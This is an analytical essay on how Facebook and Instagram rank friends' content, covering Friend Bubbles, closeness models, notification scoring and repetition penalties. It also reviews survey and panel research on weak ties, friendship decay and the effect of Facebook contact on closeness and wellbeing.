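Friend Bubbles are small pictures of a user's friends that appear on posts and Reels (short videos) those friends have liked. Tapping a picture on a Reel opens a private chat with the friend. Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) introduced the feature, and a Meta engineering article explains how it works on Reels.

The process starts with a closeness model, which predicts how close two connected users are. Facebook asks randomly chosen users whether they feel close to a specific connection in real life, along with related questions such as how often the two communicate. The model learns to predict the answers from data that Facebook also has about people who never took the survey, including their mutual friends, patterns of interaction, location and number of posts. Every week it makes predictions for trillions of connections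 between friends.

This seems to be the best measure of tie strength in any of these documents, because the question is about life outside the app. But the answer can only be yes or no, so a person may give the same answer for a sister and a pleasant colleague, and only one of the two people answers. The model's predictions will also be wrong for some pairs.

A second model learns from what people do when they see a bubble, such as liking, commenting on or resharing the video. Meta describes this as capturing closeness "in context", meaning how likely a viewer is to value content that a particular friend recommends. This differs from closeness itself, because people can be close to someone whose taste in videos they don't share. Such a friend should score high in the first model and low in the second.

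The system next gathers videos that close friends have interacted with. Meta found that such videos had been ranking poorly because the ranking models knew nothing about the relationship between viewer and friend. Its engineers therefore gave the models information about closeness, and added a new term to the existing formula for ranking videos:

P(video engagement | bubble impression)

The social term is the probability that someone will engage with a video, given that they have seen a friend's bubble on it. Engagement includes watch time, comments and likes. Adjustable weights balance the social term against the others. Facebook shows a bubble only if the estimated closeness passes a fairly strict threshold, and it uses people's responses in further training.

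To see what the new term can and cannot capture, suppose a user's colleague has liked a comedy clip and the user's sister has liked a video about growing tomatoes. Both are close enough to the user to get a bubble.

| | Probability of engagement with bubble | Without bubble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip (colleague) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Tomato video (sister) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

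The term Meta describes uses only the first column, which favours the comedy clip, but the viewer would probably have watched that clip anyway. The sister's bubble makes six times as much difference, presumably because the viewer is curious about what she is growing. A system meant to strengthen relationships would give more weight to the last column. Meta's *Machine learning helps Instagram improve notifications* (2022) describes a system for daily digests of stories that already makes this kind of comparison.

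Meta reports the success of Friend Bubbles mostly in terms of watch time. People who see bubbles spend more time watching and interacting, especially in longer sessions, and the improvement comes mainly from "deeper video consumption". In surveys, videos with bubbles get higher interest scores and more positive ratings than videos without them. But the system picked those videos because it expected the viewer to like them. Unless Meta withheld bubbles from comparable videos at random, the ratings do not show how much the friend's picture contributed.

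There are some signs of contact between friends. Viewers are more likely to comment on a video or share it privately when a friend has responded to it with love or laughter instead of a plain like. Sending a sister a video with a joke about her tomatoes is a small way to keep in touch, and for many people such messages may be a large part of how they do it. Meta says the feature is meant to make it easier to start conversations, but it gives no figures for how many chats people start from bubbles or whether pairs of friends talk more than they did before.

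The engineers also changed their minds about how to choose the friends. According to the notes for a May episode of the Meta Tech Podcast (2026), their model "had to move" from survey-based rankings of friends to real-time interaction signals. The engineering article describes a milder change, in which the two models complement each other and the survey remains a "strong foundation". In both accounts, the survey answers alone were not enough for what the team wanted to do.

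One explanation is that surveys are slow and few people answer them, whereas interactions arrive constantly. Another is that people often don't share the taste in videos of the friends they feel close to. If so, the change was reasonable for a team trying to recommend videos, and is a small piece of evidence that closeness and engagement differ. The notes do not show which explanation is right. Meta could clarify this by publishing how well the survey-based rankings predicted responses to bubbles.

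The team was surprised that the feature worked better when it showed fewer bubbles. This seems to conflict slightly with the article's finding that engagement rises with the number of friends' pictures on a video. The findings could both be true if several bubbles on one video indicate that it is good, but bubbles on too many videos become clutter.

### Notifications about friends

A notification about a friend has to pass a similar set of predictions. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, last updated in March 2025, describes two decisions: whether to send a notification within Facebook, and whether to push it to the person's phone. Some notifications, such as those about comments on a user's own posts, skip the first decision. The predictions that Meta lists are as follows:

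| Prediction | Some of the signals |
|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | Past clicks on notifications of the same type; in one model, past clicks on those from the same person, group or Page |
| Opening the app after receiving it | Age of the story it refers to; time since the person last viewed notifications |
| Wanting to receive it | Past clicks on the same type; device; time since the person was last active |
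| Reacting to the content behind it | Past clicks on the same type; whether the person is using Facebook at that moment |
| Turning off push notifications | Past clicks on the same type; time since the person was last active |

The signals listed in the third row are clicks, devices and recent activity. None of these concerns who the friend is, although the row sounds like a measure of what people value. Somebody might ignore most birthday reminders because they are about former coworkers. From these signals, the system would learn that this person does not want birthday reminders, and it might hold back the one for an old friend. The model that uses past clicks on notifications about the same friend could correct this, if there are enough of them.

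The prediction in the last row is a reason for Facebook to limit notifications. If a notification annoys someone so much that they turn off all push notifications, Facebook loses a way to reach them, and they may miss news of friends that they did want. This kind of prediction reduces only the notifications that are bad enough to make people change their settings, so it does not help someone who is mildly irritated ten times a day and never opens the settings.

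Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*, from December 2024, lists only one prediction, whether the person will click. Instagram orders the notifications by estimated engagement. The system does not handle alerts about private messages and comments, so a friend who writes directly does not have to compete for a notification. It does score notifications about what a friend posts for everyone, such as a new story. Such posts are often how people hear from friends who would not write to them individually.

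The penalties for repetition in the framework that Meta published in 2025 follow a formula. For each candidate notification, the score is:

Score = R × product of (1 − w × p)

R is the relevance score from models that Meta has trained to predict mainly clicks, but also other measures such as time spent. The product has one factor for each way notifications can be repetitive, such as having the same author or coming from the same part of the app (its "surface"). In the basic version, p is 1 if the candidate is too similar to a recent notification in that respect and 0 otherwise. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty.

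Suppose Instagram recently notified someone about a story by friend A. Now A and another friend, B, have both posted stories. A has an R of 0.9 and B has an R of 0.5. The penalty is 0.5 for a repeated author and 0.2 for a repeated surface.

Friend A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36

Friend B: 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40

B's notification is sent, if it also meets the quality threshold, although the user is much more likely to click on A's.

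The effect is limited, however. A third friend, C, whose posts the user rarely clicks on, has an R of 0.3 and a score of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is lower than A's and B's. After B's notification goes out, the author penalty also applies to B, whose score falls to 0.20, below C's. But by then A's score is back up to at least 0.36. As long as A keeps posting stories and the scores stay the same, the user never gets a notification about C. The penalties spread notifications among friends whom the user already clicks on, but do much less for a friend who has drifted away.

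A larger author penalty would help C. With a weight of 0.9, A's score would drop to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 after each notification, and C would rank first once the user had recently received notifications about both A and B. C would still have to pass the quality threshold, and the formula cannot distinguish a drifting friend the user misses from an acquaintance the user would be happy to forget. Meta plans to increase the penalties when someone has received many notifications in a short time, which would reduce the total number of notifications but would not solve this problem.

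### How much of the feed is still about friends

All of this scoring now applies to a small part of what people see. Besides the shares of Americans' time given earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reported how fast those shares were falling and how many of the posts in the feed come from friends:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent viewing friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
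| Change in that share over about two years | Down almost a quarter | Down more than a third |
| Friends' posts as a share of posts seen in the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |

The Facebook figure in the last row covers original posts by friends. A separate company breakdown gives 25 percent, possibly because it includes posts that friends reshared. The first and last rows are not directly comparable, because the first covers the whole of each app and the last covers only the main feed.

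Working backwards, we can infer that friends' content took up about 22 percent of time on Facebook and over 10 percent on Instagram in early 2023. Over the same period, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. The two sides at the trial disputed why friends' content fell, but internal documents suggest that a shortage of friends' posts was at least part of the reason. One Instagram document warned that the company was running out of posts by friends and family to show people.

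The share of Facebook time spent on friends' content can fall even if people spend as much time on it as before. If someone who used Facebook for 50 minutes a day, including 11 minutes (22 percent) on friends' content, adds 15 minutes of Reels and changes nothing else, the share falls to 17 percent, but the time spent on friends' content is still 11 minutes. The court's percentages don't show whether people watched videos in addition to friends' posts or instead of them. Friend Bubbles will make the figures even harder to interpret, because a stranger's video with a sister's picture on it still counts as unconnected content, even if the viewer watched it only because of her.

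## Surveys and interviews: what keeps friendships close and what users infer from feeds

When a feed shows people less of their friends, how much they lose depends on what keeps a friendship going and what different friends offer. Sociologists and psychologists have mostly studied these questions by asking people about their relationships. Their findings suggest that even a feed that ranked friends by closeness would show too little of some friends worth hearing from, such as former colleagues with useful news and old friends who call instead of posting.

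### Why acquaintances carry news

Granovetter's argument for weak ties starts from the overlap between friends' social circles. Suppose Ana is close to both Ben and Chloe. If she spends 60 percent of her time with Ben and 40 percent with Chloe, and those times are independent, all three will be together 24 percent of the time. Close friends also tend to be alike, so Ben and Chloe probably each resemble Ana and therefore each other. For both reasons, they will usually become at least acquaintances. Granovetter cites an analysis of 651 charts of friendship choices within groups. In 90 percent of them, two strong ties with the third tie missing occurred less often than chance would predict.

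A strong tie is therefore seldom the only route for news between two groups of people, because what Chloe tells Ana can also reach Ben directly. Granovetter calls a tie that is the only route a bridge, and a bridge almost has to be weak. Many weak ties are not bridges, but news from outside a person's circle will mostly come through weak ties.

Granovetter tested the idea on professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found the job through a contact, 16.7 percent saw that contact at least twice a week, 55.6 percent less than twice a week but more than once a year, and 27.8 percent once a year or less. Many of the contacts were old college friends or former workmates, and a chance meeting or a mutual friend had revived the connection.

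A colleague objected that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job leads would come through weak ties even if each were no more useful than a strong one. Granovetter replied that nobody had the baseline figures, and that if information flowed in proportion to time spent together, strong ties should supply far more of it. An example with invented numbers shows that the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose someone has 200 contacts and spends 80 percent of their social time with ten of them. If those ten supply 16.7 percent of job leads, each is nearly four times as likely to supply one as any of the other 190. Per hour of contact, however, the 190 supply about 20 times as many. The hourly comparison seems more relevant to feeds, because a feed distributes attention.

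The evidence in the paper is thin for such an influential idea. In *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, Watts describes it as almost entirely qualitative, with only a few statistics. Researchers did not examine the job claim on a large scale until a randomized test on LinkedIn decades later.

If Granovetter is right, ranking by closeness has a drawback. Facebook's closeness models count mutual friends, so an acquaintance who shares none with the user would tend to rank low, even though that person's news is the least likely to reach the user another way. However, the job leads in the study passed from person to person, and a former colleague's holiday photos contain no job leads. Seeing the photos might still help as the chance meetings did, by giving two people a reason to get back in touch.

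### How friendships fade

Roberts and Dunbar (2015), in *Managing Relationship Decay*, followed 25 students from a large English city for 18 months, beginning shortly before they left school. Six then stayed in the city and worked, eight went to a university there, and 11 left for universities elsewhere. At the start, the students listed all their relatives and everyone else they felt they had a personal relationship with, 1,291 people in total. They rated their emotional closeness to each person from 1 to 10 at the start and again at nine and 18 months.

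Closeness to friends fell by an average of 0.62 points from one questionnaire to the next, while closeness to relatives rose by 0.27. The students had also named an inner circle of people whose help they would seek in a crisis or whose death would devastate them. Of the 142 friends in it at the start, 69 remained at the end, compared with 102 of 145 relatives. Friends in the inner circle lost closeness about as fast as other friends, and so did friends the students had known for years.

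Distance mattered less than Roberts and Dunbar had expected. Students who went to university lost more closeness to their old friends than those who did not, but it made no difference whether the university was in the same city. New friends seem to have mattered more. Students who had made more of them by the second questionnaire later lost more closeness to their old friends. The new friends were also about as close as the old ones (an average of 4.88 compared with 4.82), so a student could lose touch with many old friends without becoming lonelier.

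To find out what slowed the decline, Roberts and Dunbar asked students how many days had passed since they last had contact with each friend by any means, and how many of five kinds of activity they had done together: sport, leisure, socializing, work or study, and holidays. Keeping in contact was more strongly linked to staying close among women than among men (coefficients of 0.71 for women and 0.20 for men), while shared activities were more strongly linked to it among men (0.73 for men and 0.38 for women). The study had only 12 women and 13 men, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable. There is more support for the general point that friendships need upkeep. *The costs of family and friends* (2011), which also covers 25 students over 18 months, reports that friendships suffered more than family ties when contact or shared activities declined.

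This means that the people a user is closest to are not always the ones who most need a place in a ranked feed. The user might rate a sister and an old school friend both 8 out of 10 for closeness, but the friendship is more likely to fade without contact. A system designed to keep relationships from fading would prioritize those that a little contact would help most. Roberts and Dunbar did not ask about reading a friend's posts, so we don't know from their study whether doing so has any of the same benefit as a phone call.

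### Facebook and distant friends

In *Facebook Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, Vitak studied which friendships people think Facebook matters for. In October 2012 she invited 3,000 staff at a large American university to take a survey, and 415 did. Most respondents were women, and the average age was 44. People asked to pick a friend tend to pick a close one, so Vitak had respondents answer questions about whoever appeared at the top left of the friends box on their Facebook profile. Facebook's software filled the box, so the choice was not strictly random, but the friends selected varied widely in closeness.

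Respondents rated statements about whether Facebook made them feel closer to this person, and whether it kept the relationship in existence. The averages, on a five-point scale, rose with distance:

| Where the friend lived | Facebook brings us closer | Facebook keeps us in touch |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 minutes' drive away | 2.70 | 2.31 |
| In between | 2.97 | 2.86 |
| More than six hours' drive away | 3.11 | 3.17 |

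The differences in the last column are larger and more reliable. Vitak also picked out 52 respondents who communicated with the friend mainly through Facebook. They felt less close to that friend than other respondents did to theirs, but gave Facebook more credit for keeping the relationship going (3.52 compared with 2.65).

Vitak found that people did not use Facebook much more with distant friends than with nearby ones. In a simple comparison, none of the nine kinds of Facebook contact she measured differed significantly between the two groups. When she compared friends of equal closeness, respondents commented more on distant friends' walls and looked at more of their photo albums, but the other seven kinds still did not differ significantly. People did meet, telephone, text and email their nearby friends more. A comment can therefore be a small addition to one friendship and most of the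 contact in another, but a system that counts comments treats the two the same.

Earlier surveys by Nicole Ellison and others had similar findings. In *The Benefits of Facebook "Friends"*, Ellison, Steinfield and Lampe surveyed 286 undergraduates and used the term "maintained social capital" for the ability to stay connected with a community one has left, such as a high school. Students who were more attached to Facebook reported more of it. In *Cultivating Social Resources on Social Network Sites*, Ellison, Vitak and colleagues surveyed 614 American adults about "bridging" social capital, which is roughly what Granovetter's weak ties provide. They discuss small signals of attention on Facebook as "social grooming", by analogy with how primates keep their allies. Birthday greetings are a typical example, and Vitak notes that they are the only messages some pairs of Facebook friends ever send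 each other.

People in Vitak's survey perceived a modest benefit. When asked whether they and the friend would fall out of touch without Facebook, they leaned toward disagreement, with an average answer of 2.28. The survey also dates from a time when friends' posts made up much more of the feed. Someone who kept up with a distant cousin in 2012 by scrolling past her photos might now have to visit her profile to see them.

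### Predicting closeness from online traces

Gilbert and Karahalios tried to find out how much of a friendship's strength is visible in its online record. They brought 35 students and staff of the University of Illinois into a laboratory and showed each a random selection of their Facebook friends. For each friend, participants moved sliders to answer five questions. How strong is the relationship? How would you feel about asking this person to lend you $100? How helpful would they be if you were looking for a job? How upset would you be if they unfriended you? If you moved to another site, how important would it be to bring them along? The participants rated 2,184 friendships, while a script collected more than 70 facts about each from Facebook.

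Answers to four of the questions were fairly closely correlated. The job question was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.45 with the strength of the relationship, compared with 0.69 for the loan question. This fits Granovetter's argument, since a poor friend can be an excellent source of job leads. It also means no single closeness score can represent everything people get from their friends.

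Gilbert and Karahalios then fitted a mostly linear model to predict the answers. The two strongest predictors were how recently a pair had last communicated on Facebook and how long ago they first had, largely because pairs who had never communicated there had much weaker ties than the rest. Exchanging more words on each other's walls predicted a stronger tie, as did having mutual friends to whom the participant was close. A difference in education predicted a weaker tie and, surprisingly, so did long private message threads. Gilbert and Karahalios suggest that close friends may need fewer words to understand each other. If so, a system that treated every extra message as a sign of closeness would sometimes rank weaker friendships above stronger ones.

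On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of relationship strength were off by about 0.10 on average, and it accounted for roughly half of the variation in the ratings. It correctly classified 87.2 percent of friendships as stronger or weaker than average. These results are good, but they probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, because Gilbert and Karahalios tested it on the same friendships they had used to build it.

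Counting messages identifies strong ties much less accurately than a fuller model does. In *Computing and Building around Tie Strength in Social Media*, Gilbert and Karahalios (2013) estimate that a rule that calls a tie strong when two people have exchanged at least ten messages is right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for their model. The model made similar kinds of mistakes on Twitter, which suggests that they are not peculiar to Facebook.

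To understand the mistakes, Gilbert and Karahalios held ten follow-up interviews about the friendships the model had judged worst. Five of the cases they describe are:

| Friend | Participant's rating | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Very close friend from high school, reached by phone, email and instant messages | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Professor who remembers the participant's name and stops to chat | 0.85 | 0.41 |
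| Former neighbor who writes from her three-year-old son's account | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Former boyfriend, hardly spoken to in six years | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Near-stranger from the same high school, with a few dozen mutual friends | 0.00 | 0.44 |

The first case is the most worrying for feed ranking. The model rated the friend, who was almost as close as anyone can be, only slightly above the near-stranger because the friendship took place outside Facebook. More Facebook data of the same kind would not fix this, but asking the participant would, which is presumably one reason Facebook later surveyed users about their closest friends.

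The former boyfriend is a different case, because the participant based her rating partly on a hope that they would become close again. She said she had thought of rating him higher. The model's score of 0.11 arguably reflected the state of the relationship but not what it meant to her. Gilbert and Karahalios doubt that a system should even try to predict some relationships like this one. Their doubt seems reasonable, since a feed that promoted his posts might help them reconcile, but it might also hurt her by showing her his wedding photos.

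### Reading a friend's silence

What people infer from a feed can also affect their friendships. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users from the Champaign, Illinois, area, chosen to roughly match the American population in gender, age, race and income. Twenty-five of them (62.5 percent) did not know Facebook filtered their feeds. They thought they were shown everything their friends posted, and that they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

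The researchers had built a program called FeedVis, which collected up to a week of posts from a participant's friends. One column listed all of these posts, and another listed only those Facebook had put in the participant's feed. A second screen grouped friends by whether their posts had appeared rarely, about half the time, or almost always.

Eleven of the 25 learned from the comparison that they had been wrong about a friend. Seven had assumed that certain friends did not post. One had thought that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Others had decided that a friend was keeping posts from them because the two were not close, or had dropped them over politics. These people had been drawing conclusions about their friends from which posts a ranking system showed them, and the friends did not know they seemed silent. Some of the friendships may have been distant anyway.

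Some of the hidden posts mattered. One participant who came across a friend's difficult news said, "I think she needs support for that," and added that she would have written something if she had seen it earlier. The friend may have wondered why she didn't respond. Engagement metrics would not have recorded this missed chance to offer support, because people can't click on a post they never see.

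Participants could also correct the system's choices. They moved an average of 43 percent of their friends to a different category, often because they wanted to see more of their family. When they judged a sample of ten posts that Facebook had shown and ten that it had hidden, they moved only 17 percent of the posts. The two figures are not quite comparable, since participants sorted friends into three categories and posts into two, but they suggest that people were fairly content with which posts Facebook picked and much less content with which friends it picked. Much of the hidden material was friends' exchanges with each other, such as birthday wishes to someone the participant didn't know.

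This helps explain why the anger often faded. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filtering. Eslami and colleagues wrote to everyone two to six months later, and 30 replied. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied, some because they now worried about what they were missing. One participant had stopped using Facebook. Another felt less snubbed when her posts got no response, because she now knew many of her friends had probably never seen them.

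Most of those who replied had changed how they used the site. Thirteen had started using settings such as the one that sorts posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends to influence what they saw. Some liked a friend's posts so that more would appear, and others became choosier about liking anything. One participant who had known about the filter all along said that she sometimes ignored people on purpose to manipulate it. A like can therefore be an attempt to influence the feed as well as a response to a friend, and a ranking system cannot easily distinguish the two.

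Bucher (2016) reached similar conclusions about behavior from 25 users who had tweeted about being confused by or unhappy with Facebook's feed. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, these users did not know exactly how the algorithm worked, but they guessed and changed what they did online as a result. Because Bucher sought out people who had complained, her study cannot show how common such feelings are.

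Far more people have presumably heard of feed algorithms by now, so the 62.5 percent figure is mainly of historical interest. But it may have become harder to tell why a friend has gone quiet. The software may be hiding her posts, she may have stopped posting, or she may be sharing her news in a private group chat that doesn't include the user.

### Streaks: a friendship with a number on it

Users can't see most of the scores that platforms give their friendships, but Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, displays one. A "Snapstreak" next to a friend's name counts how many days in a row the two people have each sent the other a photo or video within 24 hours. If either misses a day, the count resets to zero.

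Teenagers quoted in Mic's *17 teens take us inside the world of Snapchat streaks* find streaks both useful and tiresome. One described starting a streak with somebody they hadn't spoken to in a while and wanted to catch up with. Roberts and Dunbar's results suggest that this kind of contact helps maintain friendships, and the streak counter provides an excuse for it. The same teenager disliked letting streaks end because of the time already put into them. Kelly Bell, a 15-year-old in San Diego, had friends who treated streaks "mostly like business" and sent snaps every morning or night that said only "streak".

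Some users even ask a friend to log in to their account and keep their streaks going when they can't, for instance because a parent has taken their phone away. The streak count then keeps rising even though one of the two people in the streak isn't taking part.

Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, classifies streaks as "playing by appointment", in which users must do something at set times or lose a reward. It distinguishes this from "grinding", in which users collect points by repeating a task, as with Snapchat's Snapscore. The group considers such designs harmful because they can encourage excessive phone use. The worry is reasonable, but a campaign report and a set of quotations cannot show how many teenagers feel burdened by streaks or how many friendships streaks have kept going.

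A Snapchat streak is a better measure than a feed score in one respect, because both people have to act to keep it going. But it only rewards regularity. Two classmates who exchange a picture of the ceiling every morning for 300 days have a streak of 300, even if they have as little to say to each other as Granovetter's newspaper vendor and a regular customer.

### What people can and cannot report about cause

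People are the best source on how close they feel to a friend and what they thought when the friend went quiet. No platform's logs would show the mistaken beliefs that Eslami and colleagues found. But people's answers are much weaker evidence of what caused a friendship to change.

Some women in Roberts and Dunbar's study grew less close to friends they contacted less. The reduced contact may have weakened the friendships, or the women may have called less often because they already felt less close. A demanding course may also have used up the time and interest that both contact and closeness required. Roberts and Dunbar compared changes across each student's own friends, which rules out the possibility that some women are more sociable and more affectionate toward everybody, but does not rule out the other three explanations.

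Vitak's respondents had an even harder task because they had to imagine the friendship without Facebook. Someone who would have telephoned instead has no way of knowing that. People who like Facebook may also credit it for everything, but that would not explain why they credited it more for distant friends than for nearby ones. This difference is therefore more convincing than the ratings themselves.

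In all of these surveys, only one of the two friends answered. Granovetter assumed for simplicity that ties are equally strong in both directions, and Gilbert and Karahalios had no way to check this. The near-stranger whom a participant rated at 0 had sent the friend request, and may have rated the tie higher.

FeedVis came closest to an experiment. Participants were surprised when they saw the hidden posts, so there is little doubt that the posts caused the surprise. The changes they reported months later are less certain, because the study had no comparison group and a quarter of the participants did not reply. Studies that combine surveys with server logs can measure people's contact without relying on their memory of it, but only random assignment can show whether the contact made them closer.

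## Panel studies linking Facebook activity to closeness and wellbeing

To find out whether contact changes a friendship, researchers can survey the same people several times and compare their answers with a platform's records of their activity between surveys. Moira Burke, a researcher at Facebook, and Robert Kraut, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in two studies. One measured how close people felt to particular friends, and the other how they felt about their lives.

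### What repeated surveys can rule out

Researchers call this design a panel study. Burke and Kraut predicted each answer from the same person's answer a month earlier and from the contact during the month. For closeness, the equation was roughly:

closeness now = constant + 0.76 × closeness a month ago + sum of (coefficient × contact during the month) + controls

The controls include age, sex and whether the two people are related. Suppose a user rates her sister 7 for closeness and a former colleague 3, and exchanges far more comments with her sister. A single survey would show a correlation between comments and closeness, even if the comments had no effect. The panel equation in effect compares friendships that began the month with the same rating, so it doesn't attribute the sister's higher starting rating to that month's comments.

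Following the same people over time can change the conclusion drawn from a single survey. Kraut and Burke's review article *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* (2015) describes an earlier survey in which people who communicated with someone over the Internet also tended to phone and see that person more. When the researchers followed the same respondents over time, greater Internet use went with a decline in visits.

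Server logs remove another source of error, because people are bad at reporting what they do online. People also tend to overestimate how often they talk to those they feel close to, which makes contact and closeness look more strongly related than they are.

Three problems remain, two of which also affected Roberts and Dunbar's study. An outside event can change both a friendship and the amount of contact, and growing closer can lead to more contact within the same month. The third problem is that a careless answer can look like a change in closeness. If someone who would normally rate a friend 6 taps 5 by mistake, next month's rating will probably return to 6. The friends will meanwhile have exchanged as many comments as people at 6 usually do, and the regression will link those comments to a gain in closeness that never happened. Ratings in consecutive months had a correlation of 0.91,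 so such errors were probably small, but the effects were also small.

### Which contact went with growing closer

For *Growing Closer on Facebook* (2014), Burke and Kraut surveyed users in June, July and August 2011. Each respondent named up to six people they felt closest to, and the software added randomly chosen Facebook friends to bring the total to eight. Respondents rated their closeness to each person from 1 to 7. The analysis covers 26,134 friendships of the 3,649 people who completed at least two consecutive surveys.

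The researchers divided Facebook activity into three kinds. Directed communication is between the two friends and can be either composed (messages, comments and wall posts) or one-click (likes and pokes). Passive consumption means looking at a friend's posts, photos or profile without responding. Broadcasting means posting to a wider audience.

The coefficients in the table below are in points on the seven-point closeness scale, but the unit of contact differs between rows. For contact outside Facebook, the unit is one step on a five-step scale of self-reported frequency, such as from "a few times per month" to "a few times per week". For Facebook activity, it is one standard deviation of the logarithm of the recorded count, so a rise from 20 messages to 40 counts about as much as a rise from two to four. For broadcasting, Burke and Kraut equate this unit with roughly one more status update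 a month.

| Contact during the month | Change in closeness |
|---|---|
| In person | 0.08 |
| By phone | 0.10 |
| Online, outside Facebook | 0.11 |
| Composed messages from the friend | 0.02 |
| Composed messages to the friend | 0.01 |
| Likes and pokes from the friend | 0.01 (not statistically significant) |
| Likes and pokes to the friend | 0.00 |
| Reading the friend's news | 0.02 |
| Friend's broadcasts | −0.03 |
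| User's own broadcasts | −0.02 |

The Facebook effects are tiny. Closeness ratings had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a change of 0.02 points is about 1 percent of a standard deviation, which is far too small to notice in a single friendship.

The table splits directed Facebook contact into four overlapping measures, which divide any effect of that contact among them, so it does not support the conclusion that a phone call is worth five times as much as a message. Burke and Kraut's supplementary regressions combine the four measures. In one of them, directed Facebook contact has a coefficient of 0.05 for friends who are not relatives, compared with 0.08 for contact in person and 0.11 for contact by phone.

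The units still differ, and Burke and Kraut warn that the comparison is misleading anyway, because their figures for calls and visits come from respondents' memories. They think attachment inflates those figures, but ordinary forgetfulness would push the coefficients toward zero, so the net error is hard to judge. Burke and Kraut also report that Facebook contact explained 7.1 percent of the variation that the rest of the model left unexplained, about as much as other contact did. I would not rely on that figure, because it is surprisingly large for coefficients this small.

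Small monthly effects can add up if the contact continues. With a coefficient of 0.05, and 0.76 of each month's closeness carrying over to the next, a lasting increase of one standard deviation in directed contact would eventually raise closeness by 0.05 / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.21 points, with 0.19 of that coming within nine months. The nine-month gain is about 3 percent of the scale's range, while the friendships in Roberts and Dunbar's study lost about 7 percent of their scale's range over the same period. The two samples were very different, and the calculation treats the coefficient as causal, but it suggests that regular messages could offset a noticeable part of a friendship's usual decline.

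Burke and Kraut expected reading a friend's news to matter less than receiving a message, but found no difference. However, they measured reading by counting profile views, photo views and clicks on feed stories. Someone who opens a friend's profile has already decided to look that friend up. The result is therefore weak evidence about posts that a person only scrolls past, the kind of exposure a ranking system adds when it moves a friend up the feed.

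The negative coefficients for broadcasts hold the amount of reading constant, so they do not mean that posting itself harms friendships. If a user reads five posts by each of two friends, and one friend wrote six while the other wrote 30, the user has missed one post by the first friend and 25 by the second. Burke and Kraut suggest that unread posts account for the decline in closeness, and conclude that broadcasts have little value unless they reach the right audience.

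Facebook contact made no measurable difference to closeness between relatives. Directed contact also mattered much less for people who already talked several times a week by other means, which fits Vitak's finding that people credit Facebook most for their distant friendships. New friendships gained no more from this contact than old ones.

Likes had no clear effect on average, but they can lead to closer contact. One respondent's sister, who had not spoken to her for two years, sent a friend request, liked a few pictures, moved on to short comments and then messages, and finally invited her to visit. A model that covers one month at a time would capture little of the likes' contribution to the visit.

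### Comments from close friends and wellbeing

Burke and Kraut's 2016 study, *The Relationship Between Facebook Use and Well-Being Depends on Communication Type*, used the same method to study how people felt about their lives. Spice (2016) reports in *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better* that its 1,910 participants lived in 91 countries and took three monthly surveys. The 2015 review describes what appears to be the same panel, with 1,927 respondents who rated up to eight friends each. Since the closeness study chose friends in the same way, the two studies may share some participants.

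To separate close friends from acquaintances, the researchers trained a model on the ratings and used it to estimate each respondent's closeness to all their other Facebook friends. They counted anyone who scored 5 or above as a close tie. The typical respondent had 38 close ties, compared with about 11 people in the average inner circle in Roberts and Dunbar's study. The study's results were similar when the researchers used stricter cutoffs.

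Wellbeing improved when people received composed messages from close ties. It did not improve when they received likes or viewed posts that friends had written for a wide audience. Burke and Kraut (2016), in *Online or offline*, give the sizes:

| Activity | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|
| About 50 more comments than average from close friends | Life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness improved by 1–3% |
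| Comments from acquaintances | Improvements of 0.5–1.5% |
| Reading more about acquaintances | Negative mood rose by about 1% |

They call these effects "all pretty small". Yet the university's announcement compared 60 comments a month from close friends to getting married or having a baby. Both can be accurate, because wellbeing changes little from month to month, even for many people who have just been through a major event. The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. In the 2015 review, the comments raised perceived social support about as much as a death in the family did, and bereaved people report more support because others come to their aid.

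The accounts conflict on whether depression, stress and negative mood improved with messages from close friends. The 2015 review reports that all three did, whereas *Online or offline* reports no change in any of them. The evidence is therefore stronger for greater satisfaction and support than for less distress.

### What a count of interactions would miss

A platform that counted only total interactions would treat 60 likes and 60 comments alike, even though only the comments were associated with better wellbeing. Facebook's MSI metric did give a substantial comment many more points than a like.

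Reading friends' posts is harder to score because it was associated with feeling closer to a friend but not with feeling better about life. A metric built on wellbeing surveys would give it no weight, while one built on closeness might weight it as heavily as a message. Neither would be a mistake, because people can value knowing that an old friend's daughter has graduated without being any happier that month.

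The benefits in the wellbeing study also went to the person who received the comments, whereas a feed score usually predicts whether the viewer will write one. To use these findings, a ranking system would have to estimate what a comment would mean to the friend who gets it. If lonely people do benefit more, the system would also have to give a second comment on a lonely person's post more weight than a two-hundredth comment on a popular post.

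Prompting people to comment might not produce the same benefit. Burke and Kraut argue that a message shows care partly because it takes effort, and they suspect that a generic "happy birthday" may do no more than a like. If a platform made comments easier to send to increase their number, each comment might mean less.

### Active and passive use

In December 2017, a month before Mosseri announced the change to MSI, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) concluded from the company's own and other research that social media's effect on wellbeing depends on how people use it. Many researchers had adopted a simple version of this idea, in which active use, such as posting and messaging, improves wellbeing and passive use, such as scrolling, reduces it.

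Burke and Kraut's results do not fit well with the view that active use helps and passive use does not. Broadcasting had no benefit in either study even though it is active, and passive reading was associated with growing closer. The findings depend at least as much on who is communicating with whom as on whether the use is active or passive.

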